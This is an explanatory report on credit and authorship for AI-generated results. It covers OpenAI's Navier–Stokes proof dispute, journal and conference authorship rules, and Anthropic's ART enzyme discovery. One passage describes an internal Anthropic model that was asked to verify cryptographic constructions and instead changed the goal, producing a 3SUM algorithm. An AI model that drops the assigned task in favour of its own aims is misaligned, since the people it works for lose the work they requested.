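| 5–6 September | OpenAI's agents finish the proof; the Lean check takes 17 more hours | OpenAI's account |
| 6 September | OpenAI staff and Buckmaster talk | Both sides, who disagree about what was on offer |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, just before midnight | Public |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof of C and D | Public |
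| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force | Public |

### What OpenAI knew and what it offered

Both sides agree that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted OpenAI to start. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "we were curious if ours could do it too". The two sides disagree about how much information reached the company. OpenAI says it heard only that prize problems had been solved, and realised later whose work the rumour was about. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI.

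Buckmaster's suspicion rests mainly on the method. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes him as saying that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to reach the prize through a smooth outside force. OpenAI says it tried every version of the problem. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers, so the agents could have found the method without a leak.

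The change of direction during the run is harder to assess. If the Euler agents started with the others, they finished on about 3 or 4 September, and OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after that. Buckmaster was writing to the company on those same days. He says his email named no equation, but he is well known for work on fluids, so a reader could have guessed which one he meant. OpenAI says the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising. That alone could explain the change, but an outsider cannot tell whether the email encouraged it too.

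OpenAI has also given differing accounts of how similar the two teams' work is. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, told reporters that the company had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. He denied that their work had influenced the proof.

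The accounts of 6 September differ more. OpenAI says that it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority in a joint announcement. It says it also offered to show them all its prompts and, later, the proof.

Buckmaster describes two proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write the paper on Navier–Stokes and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He alleges that Bubeck complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic and twice said he wanted him removed as an author. He also alleges that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

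If Buckmaster's account is right, the second proposal would have been a poor basis for authorship, whatever its motive. It would have put his name on the paper, though he had not seen the proof, and left his collaborator's name off because of the collaborator's employer.

### Who deserves credit for what

Mathematicians' rules on priority are mostly unwritten. A result belongs to whoever first makes a full proof public, and people who reach it independently at about the same time usually share the credit. Anyone may build on a published idea if they cite it. Someone who learns of an unpublished idea in confidence, for example as a referee, should not use it without permission.

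Nobody seriously disputes that the strategy behind both September results came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Fefferman called the two Spaniards the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites them and a third mathematician, Fan Zheng. The citation satisfies the rule on published ideas, but it is modest recognition for people who supplied the approach. Grigori Perelman, who solved the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, turned down the prize partly because he thought that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had completed, deserved as much credit as he did.

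Buckmaster and Alpöge have the best claim to have chosen the target. They had quietly picked the smooth-force route when few others were on it, and news of their progress prompted OpenAI to look at the prize problems. If OpenAI heard only a rumour, it used nothing told in confidence and broke no established rule. But knowing that a famous problem has become solvable is valuable. Human rivals who heard such a rumour would usually have needed months or years to catch up, so the people with the idea kept most of their lead, whereas OpenAI needed four days. Tao, quoted in Live Science, fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions if a rumour is enough to set off such an effort. That seems to be the strongest complaint against OpenAI, and it holds even if everything the company says is true.

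If the rumour also included the method, the company owed the pair an acknowledgement for it, and arguably should have asked before starting.

The credit for the proofs is easier to divide. Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to publish a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, as OpenAI recognises. OpenAI was first with Navier–Stokes under a smooth force, and the pair were first to publish a Navier–Stokes blowup without one. Groups can release related work at nearly the same time without any leak. On 8 September Tao (2026) reported that a third group, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, had just released independent work on the Euler equations. They had used the more usual computer-based approach to find a promising candidate for a blowup, but did not have a proof.

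It is less clear who at OpenAI should share in the credit. The company is the named author of its paper. Buckmaster says Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", and that a whole team's involvement came out only during the calls. OpenAI's published account supports him on the team's involvement. It describes staff choosing problems, moving agents and carrying ideas between groups. Readers still can't tell from these accounts who had the central idea.

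OpenAI supplied the computing power. Quanta Magazine reports that Bubeck estimated its cost at several million dollars, and company representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Papers customarily thank whoever paid for a telescope but don't list them as an author. But money mattered more here than it usually does in mathematics, because it paid for the search itself. The European Mathematical Society welcomed the achievement but called it a major problem that other mathematicians could not use the model.

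The remaining work is explanation. Tao sees solving these problems as only a proxy for understanding them. He had warned on 3 September that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks more rewriting their proofs, but published early because of OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

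*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the November results in order of how well people had digested them. It begins with a paper by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that gives a human-readable proof for the Euler equations without an outside force. OpenAI had reported solving that problem in September, so by OpenAI's dates the three were not the first to find a proof, but they deserve credit for one that people can follow. Tao described the Navier–Stokes paper as technically readable but in need of a proper write-up. Both papers have Lean versions and involved heavy use of AI.

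The November Navier–Stokes proof constructs an approximate solution numerically and then establishes that an exact one lies nearby. Most of the field had been following this computer-based route, and in this case much of the credit for the strategy therefore belongs to researchers other than Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### Unpublished work in a company's tool

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, the company did not answer the question about training, but told him that the model did not look up user data.

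A customer's ideas could reach an AI company's models in two ways. An employee or an agent could read the customer's files. Or the company could train a model on them, and the model could become better at a certain kind of argument without anyone knowing why. OpenAI denies the first outright, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It called the second unlikely, but wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

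De-identifying data protects privacy by removing names and other personal details, but it does not protect credit. A mathematical idea is just as useful without its author's name, and removing the name removes the evidence of who had the idea.

How OpenAI may use such drafts depends on the type of account. Axios reports that, by default, OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers type or receive. It may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Live Science could not establish which kind of agreement covered Buckmaster's use of Codex. Permission to train on a draft is different from permission to compete with its author. Referees have a duty not to exploit the unpublished papers they read, but a software customer has to rely on the contract.

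The pair had their Euler proof on 15 August. OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August and was still training it during the run. The drafts containing the August breakthrough could therefore have reached the training data in time, but the dates do not show that they did.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can read OpenAI's proof and run the Lean version to confirm that the theorem is true, but this doesn't show where the idea came from. The company offered to show the pair its prompts, which would reveal what staff told the agents but not what the model had learned in training. Similar methods are weak evidence of copying, because both teams drew on the same published papers. An unusual step in OpenAI's proof that had previously appeared only in the pair's private drafts would be much stronger evidence.

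Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, while stressing that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone. To be useful, the investigation would need OpenAI's training records and the settings of his account. The question has also come up in biology, where researchers in Copenhagen have complained about a discovery that Anthropic announced after they had shared similar unpublished work with Claude.

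### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter. They call AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks detrimental to mathematics, but do not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes by name. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text of the letter.

The medallists argue that a famous problem was valuable because solving it used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that wants to demonstrate its model needs only the answer. If companies produce answers faster than people can absorb them, they argue, the answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

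The letter argues that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, and that this "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions". It adds that ideas from AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. It accepts that AI could speed up real understanding, and leaves the outcome to the people who control the technology. It proposes no specific rule on attribution, disclosure or the use of customers' data.

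More than 7,000 people had signed the letter by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In a response on that site, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will age badly. He points out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, as well as arguments too long for any one person to absorb fully. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies but argues that mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with great care either. He also notes that the signatories admit they released the letter too quickly to consult widely.

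Nguyen has a point about understanding, which can come later and from other people. Attribution is harder to postpone. Mathematicians can study a published proof for years, but the people who know which drafts, rumours and prompts went into it may not keep their records that long.

### The million dollars

The version with an outside force qualifies for the prize. Statement C explicitly allows a smooth force, and OpenAI's proof establishes both C and D. Fefferman said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Some mathematicians may find the version without a force more natural, because everything that happens then comes from the fluid itself.

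Nobody can receive the Millennium Prize money for this problem before late 2028. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* summarises the Clay Institute's rules, under which the institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance among mathematicians. A Lean check can remove doubts about correctness, but it does not shorten the wait.

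OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. It had already spent more than the prize is worth, and its stated goal was to report on its models' progress. Buckmaster says that during the September calls OpenAI also offered, if it published second, to say that he and Alpöge deserved the prize, although the two had not solved the problem at that point.

Since November they have had a possible claim of their own, because a force of zero is smooth, so a blowup without any outside force can also satisfy statement C. If OpenAI does not claim the prize, the institute may have to decide whether a proof that came after OpenAI's can win it.

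## Papers by human authors when a model supplied the main ideas

OpenAI signed its Navier–Stokes paper with the company's name. On 23 November 2026, three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, put their names on a paper that solved another long-open problem, although they credit a model with the main ideas.

The problem is to find a minimum spanning tree. If an engineer knows what it would cost to lay cable between various pairs of towns, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. Computer scientists already had a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network, but it makes random choices, and they wanted an equally fast one that doesn't. The best method without randomness was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function. That factor stays below five for any network that could exist, so closing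 the gap had almost no practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, nevertheless calls it a huge open problem, and mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on it.

He also quotes the authors' statement that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

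Other researchers already cite the result under the three authors' names. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, lists it as "KPS26", after their initials. The citation doesn't mention the model, but anyone who opens the cited paper can find out about it.

Human bylines cover very different divisions of labour between authors and models, and don't show which applies. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with discovering a first algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to approximate. Its authors simplified both and replaced one of the algorithm's components. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) strengthens a result its authors had already proved. GPT-6 Astra suggested that the stronger result was true and offered an approach, but the authors ended up writing a substantially different proof. *Constant-Round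 Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that its authors developed the ideas "through discussions with" a model, which leaves the model's contribution unclear. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) has a sole author, who devised the method alone and had AI help with the coding and experiments.

### Two results from companies' internal models

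The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many researchers assumed that no method could be much faster. They also assumed that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points requires about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The improvements are tiny, but researchers had used the two assumptions as evidence that many other problems were hard.

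Claude found the algorithm by accident. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in cryptography, and asked it to verify and improve some constructions whose security depends on a certain problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It produced 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) during the session, with no human input. In most AI discoveries people choose the problem, but here the employee chose only the area and the model changed the goal.

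Anthropic gave the two professors the algorithm in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and offered them compensation and access to the public version of Claude. They reworked the presentation, replaced one of the model's steps with published results, and derived a new version that refutes three more conjectures. They had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, so they were well placed to see why this one worked. After they finished writing, Anthropic used a model to check the main results in Lean.

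Drug companies used to have articles drafted and then recruit well-known doctors as authors, so medical editors have long been suspicious when a company supplies the material and academics sign it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoided the worst of this by explaining where the algorithm came from and proving new theorems themselves. But Anthropic chose who would present its model's result, and had an obvious interest in the choice. The professors mention the offer of compensation in their acknowledgements but don't state whether they accepted it, which readers would probably like to know.

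OpenAI made a different choice in May 2026, after one of its internal models settled a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He built a grid in which the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, Noga Alon calls the solution "an outstanding achievement".

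OpenAI is the only author of the paper that announced the disproof. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a group of nine mathematicians distilled, simplified and verified the model's argument. Khanna, Putterman and Song did much the same work on a model's spanning-tree argument. They are credited with a discovery, while the nine signed a set of remarks on someone else's, mostly because of who ran the model in each case.

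Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses who should have signed OpenAI's paper. His co-blogger had named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Fortnow agreed, and compared OpenAI's paper with the one confirming the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. He thought OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, and name someone to handle legal matters.

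The list would be an improvement, since a company name alone credits everybody and leaves no particular person responsible for the proof. But the comparison with ATLAS is not exact, because the physicists built their detector to look for particles like the Higgs, whereas most of OpenAI's engineers were building a general-purpose model and had no part in choosing or solving Erdős's problem. Under American patent guidance, that work would not make them inventors. OpenAI has kept to its practice anyway. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) cites a 23 September preprint on colouring the plane with the company as author.

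Fortnow also argued that a model becomes a tool once its developer releases it. An outsider who solves an open problem with a public model, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but need not add the company as an author. The spanning-tree paper's author list is correct by that rule. The 3SUM paper is harder to reconcile with it, because the model was internal and Anthropic is not an author.

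It seems more useful to ask who set the model to work. In the unit-distance case, OpenAI both developed the model and ran it, and its claim to authorship comes from running it. Releasing the model would not have changed what OpenAI's staff had already done with it. On this view, the person most obviously missing from the 3SUM paper is the Anthropic employee, though that person asked for something else and gave no further input, so their claim is weak.

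### The medical editors' four criteria

The best-known definition of authorship comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). It does not bind computer scientists, whose customs are looser, but it separates several things that the spanning-tree case pulls apart. An author must:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
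2. draft the work, or revise it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the version for publication;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and see that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part get a proper investigation and answer.

An author has to meet all four. The journals thank people who meet only some of them in the acknowledgements.

| Criterion | Khanna, Putterman and Song | 6.2 Astra |
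|---|---|---|
| Conception, or analysis | Weak on conception, arguable on analysis | Met |
| Drafting or critical revision | Met | Probably met |
| Final approval | Met | Not met in any meaningful sense |
| Accountability | Met | Not met |

By their own account, the three contributed very little to the conception. They may have picked the problem, but it was famous, so picking it took no special insight. The first criterion's clause about data helps them more. A proof contains no data, but checking whether a machine's argument is correct and finding which parts are unnecessary is a kind of analysis. The word "or" in the criterion therefore makes it easier to meet than the American test for inventors, which depends only on conception. A strict editor could object that referees also check other people's finished arguments and do not become authors by doing so.

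The authors clearly meet the second criterion because they simplified and clarified the argument. The model probably meets it too, since it produced the original argument.

The third criterion is approval of the final version. An author's approval matters because the author can refuse, and the paper then cannot appear under that name. A user could ask the model whether it approves and get an answer, but nobody needs the model's consent, and a user who disliked the answer could ask again.

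The model can do some of what the fourth criterion requires. It could probably answer a reader's question about a particular step, and might repair a mistake faster than the authors would. But OpenAI may have withdrawn it in five years, and an editor cannot sanction it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, excludes AI tools from authorship partly because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work", as quoted in Computational Complexity. COPE adds that a tool is not a legal person, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

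A model cannot meet authorship requirements such as being accountable for a paper, approving its text, declaring competing interests and signing a licence. Each of these is a commitment, and a model has no standing to make one.

On the strictest reading, nobody meets all four criteria, so the paper has no author, much as the chemist's molecule had no inventor. The consequences are milder here, because lacking a true inventor invalidates a patent, while a theorem is true whoever signs it. An editor would have to either read the first criterion generously or reject a correct and important result. The generous reading is the sensible choice, as long as the authors disclose what the model did. The Navier–Stokes proposal that Buckmaster describes would have failed even a generous reading, because he would have signed a proof he had not seen.

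### What journals, arXiv and conferences require

The major journals' policies resemble COPE's. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) reports that leading editorial policies, including *Nature*'s, exclude generative models from authorship and leave responsibility with the human contributors. *Science* went further in January 2023 and banned AI-generated text, but that November it began allowing authors to use AI if they disclosed it.

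arXiv, the server where mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, set out its policy in 2023. Authors must report significant use of AI tools and may not list a tool as an author. Each person who signs takes full responsibility for the whole content, however it came about.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many of the main computer science conferences, also allows AI-generated content. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ACM conference on fairness and accountability is moving closer to that policy. In 2026 the conference prohibited authors from using language models to generate text. For 2027 they may do so if they disclose it and remain fully responsible. They must also disclose when a model generated ideas, and they still cannot list a model as an author.

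These rules require the human authors to be honest about the model and someone to take responsibility, and the spanning-tree authors appear to have met both requirements. Apart from the ICMJE's first criterion, none of the rules requires the human authors to have had the idea.

Most authors disclose very little about their use of AI. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI, but about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. Authors have a reason not to disclose it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites evidence that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped with it. The theoretical computer scientists quoted above are much more open, perhaps because their readers can check a proof without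 trusting the person who wrote it. These figures predate the 2026 results, which may have made it less embarrassing to admit that a model had the idea.

### Should a model be an author?

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) concludes that even AI systems that can do research independently do not qualify as authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. He also objects to calling them scientists. He argues that people who use these systems must oversee and manage them carefully, disclose accurately what the systems contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

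The opposing view is that authorship should follow contribution. Readers use an author list to learn where a result came from, so a list that omits the main source of the ideas misinforms them. The ICMJE wants anyone who meets its first criterion to have a chance to meet the second and third, so that a senior researcher cannot drop a junior colleague by withholding the draft. A proponent of this view can argue that excluding the model is similar, since the model supplied the idea and the rules give it no way to meet the other criteria.

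Human authors do not always meet the standard either. Mirończuk reports an argument by Levy (2025) that in very large collaborations, often no one can answer for the whole paper. A physicist who calibrated one component of a detector cannot defend the statistics but is still an author. Levy concludes that editors cannot exclude AI merely because it cannot answer for a whole paper. Journals also accept dead authors, who cannot approve the final version or respond to criticism.

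These examples show that answerability comes in degrees, but they are weaker evidence that a model has any. The physicist can answer for the calibration and can lose a job for faking it. A dead author could have answered while alive, and living colleagues usually take over the duty. A model never had the duty to pass on, so someone else must take it on from the start. If the humans do that anyway, adding the model's name gives readers information about the work but nobody extra to hold responsible. A clear statement in the paper or a formal record of contributions can provide the same information.

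Mirończuk's own test is whether a contributor can understand, justify and defend each claim within his or her part of the work, even if the contributor could not have produced the result alone. The spanning-tree authors would normally pass, because people who have verified and simplified a proof can usually defend it. Mirończuk excludes models partly because he thinks they cannot understand, justify or defend claims. This is less convincing, since models now produce proofs that pass a mechanical check and can often explain them when asked. Editors do not need to settle the philosophical dispute over whether that counts as understanding, because they can rely on his other reason, that a model is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

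Fortnow imagines a professor who writes a paper by email with a student, each contributing equally. The professor then learns that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow would remove the student, but he finds it strange for the professor to sign alone when half the ideas came from elsewhere. Pennock's position supports the removal because the student cannot answer for the ideas, but a single name still looks wrong under the contribution view. A sole byline with a prominent note about ChatGPT is probably the best available answer, though it gives the professor more credit than half the work deserves.

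Agents4Science, an online conference held by James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and main contributor, with people as supporting authors. AI systems also did the first round of reviewing. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. It showed that organisers can list a model as first author without much difficulty, but the human co-authors still had to take responsibility for the papers. The 2025 models were far weaker than the ones behind the 2026 results, so the accepted papers are poor evidence of what such a conference would attract now.

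### STOC asks authors to explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), an ACM conference and one of the most selective in its field, now requires authors to understand the work they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. The programme committee of 99 researchers feared that such authors would give talks and be unable to answer basic questions.

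The committee also feared the volume of submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years. Submissions to two other theory conferences had just risen by 50% and 66%, and those to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

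STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission, so OpenAI could not have entered its unit-distance paper under the company's name alone. No one may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly and disclose any substantive use of AI, but not minor copy-editing.

The most unusual rule requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas, the difficulties and the earlier work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may prepare the slides with AI but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. If the authors miss the video deadline, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn.

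This requirement tests accountability but doesn't establish who had the idea. Khanna, Putterman and Song could pass it easily, and the student in Fortnow's example probably could not. But the test is fairly weak, because only one author has to speak, a determined person can rehearse a talk that a model wrote, and the committee cannot ask a recording follow-up questions. The instructions also don't require reviewers to watch any of the videos, and 1,665 videos at 25 minutes each would take nearly 700 hours to watch. The rule may work mainly by discouraging people who know they could not give the talk. The committee calls the policies experiments.

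Submissions more than doubled despite the limit of five per author, which suggests that the limit did little to control the total. It restrains a few very productive people but doesn't affect newcomers who each submit one or two papers.

### Hiring and careers

A paper is also evidence about the person who wrote it. Universities use past work to judge what a candidate will do next, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that this stops working when evaluators cannot separate the human's contribution from the machine's. Solving a famous problem used to be strong evidence of rare ability, but it may now show that the candidate had access to a good model and the judgment to give it the right question. Recommendation letters lose value in the same way if models write them.

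Suppose a department responded by considering all of a candidate's papers from before the middle of 2026 but only a few later ones, and by examining how well the candidate understands them. The cut-off would treat earlier papers as more reliable evidence of ability, which would favour people who already had a record by then. A student who began research in the autumn of 2026 would have no earlier papers. The examination would be fairer to newcomers and harder to fake than a recorded video, because the committee could keep asking questions.

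The large increase in papers may also hurt junior researchers more than senior ones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a simulation by Jiang (2025) in which AI drives up submissions. Early adopters gain, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior faculty at less prestigious institutions lose the most.

AI results create new work for people. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 of them. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs, though some came with Lean certificates, and that a race to understand them had begun. Moshkovitz told him that the proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years read like something written by a person on psychedelics. Someone has to turn such proofs into mathematics that others can learn and use, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did with theirs.

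Early-career researchers could do much of this work, if they learn enough to do it well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues on people learning to program with a language model. Those who had it generate solutions covered more material but understood less, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. A doctoral student who spends a year working through a machine's proof is more like the people who asked for explanations. But if hiring committees discount the resulting paper because a model supplied the idea, students will have good reason to spend the year prompting a model for new theorems instead.

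## The CRISPR-like enzyme: how much of a discovery did the agents make?

A mathematical discovery is complete once somebody has checked the proof, even if people still argue over whose it is. But a biologist can notice a new pattern in a stretch of DNA years before anyone works out what it does. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had noticed such a pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls it an autonomous discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within a week, a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had known about the pattern for more than a year and had been sharing its unpublished work with Claude.

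### What the agents found

CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. It includes an array of short DNA repeats, which stores the sequences that guide a cutting enzyme to its target. Anthropic's agents were looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, rather than for CRISPR systems.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters. About 950 agents worked on the survey for 21 hours. They collected roughly 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them.

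One of the 20 was a system Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which are bacterial viruses with unusually large genomes. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array of units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claims novelty only for the array and the partner gene.

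According to 张 (2026), in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the agent was examining the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase when it came across a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared them with known families, counted the units, searched the literature and submitted the system for people to review. In its notes, the agent called the DNA "spectacular" and wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye".

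Anthropic's scientists then found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The repeats therefore probably do something, but nobody knows what. According to the technical report, the enzyme has not been shown to be active. There is also no evidence that ART can edit genes. The work appeared on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October, and Anthropic's revised announcement of 28 October still described the function as unknown.

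### What people did

According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the lab work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the technical report describes a larger role for them. The search ran "without human intervention", but in the phase that followed, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

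| Stage | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Worked on training Claude in biology, chose the enzyme family, wrote the prompt | No part |
| The 21-hour search | No part, by Anthropic's account | Collected the enzymes, chose candidates, noticed the repeats, wrote 20 reports |
| Later analysis | Reviewed the reports and directed the work | Wrote and ran the code |
| Laboratory | Did all the experiments | No hands-on work |

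Anthropic says a single team handled everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. Some of the scientists' expertise may therefore have reached the agents through Claude's training rather than through the prompt.

### The objection from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, first came across these enzymes in 2022. He and his colleagues nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and studied them for four years without publishing. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the systems on a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding."

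Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't show that it did. In September he told the New York Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. In October he told CNN he found it more plausible that the search had relied on much more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Who deserves credit depends on which of these explanations is right. If Claude had learned about the repeats from the Copenhagen drafts, Mestre's team would deserve some of the credit for what the agents found. If Anthropic's biologists had steered the agents towards a promising place, the credit would belong to them, and nobody would have taken anything from Mestre's team.

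Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team cannot read them. This denial is firmer than the one OpenAI gave in the Navier–Stokes dispute, but outsiders cannot check it.

The part of the reply about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, who claims only to have seen the repeats earlier. Even if his account is correct, his team would lose priority because it did not publish first. He could support his account by releasing a dated draft, which would show what the team knew and when, but not whether any of it reached the model.

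Other researchers may have known too. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." He could have meant the enzymes alone or the repeats as well. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford group had earlier found a system with some similarities.

### Testing how much the model contributed

Whether Mestre saw the repeats first doesn't determine how much help Claude's agents needed to find them. To measure the model's contribution, outsiders would want to see the prompt, the logs and the human choices that shaped the search, and ideally a rerun with any hints removed.

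If the prompt mentioned repeats, partner genes or jumbo phages, the agents were following instructions. By 张's account, Anthropic's staff only asked Claude to search a large body of DNA for new reverse transcriptases worth attention. If that is right, the focus on repeats came from Claude.

But a prompt can contain a lot of help. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, with minimal human involvement beyond the initial prompt. That prompt was about 30,000 tokens long (roughly 20,000 words). Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) is still a good model for reporting such work. The company released the prompt and the data, and a footnote lists what its staff did, such as approving network access and ordering the finished designs. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, whereas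 the laboratory evidence for ART comes from Anthropic itself, and the technical report's six authors all work there.

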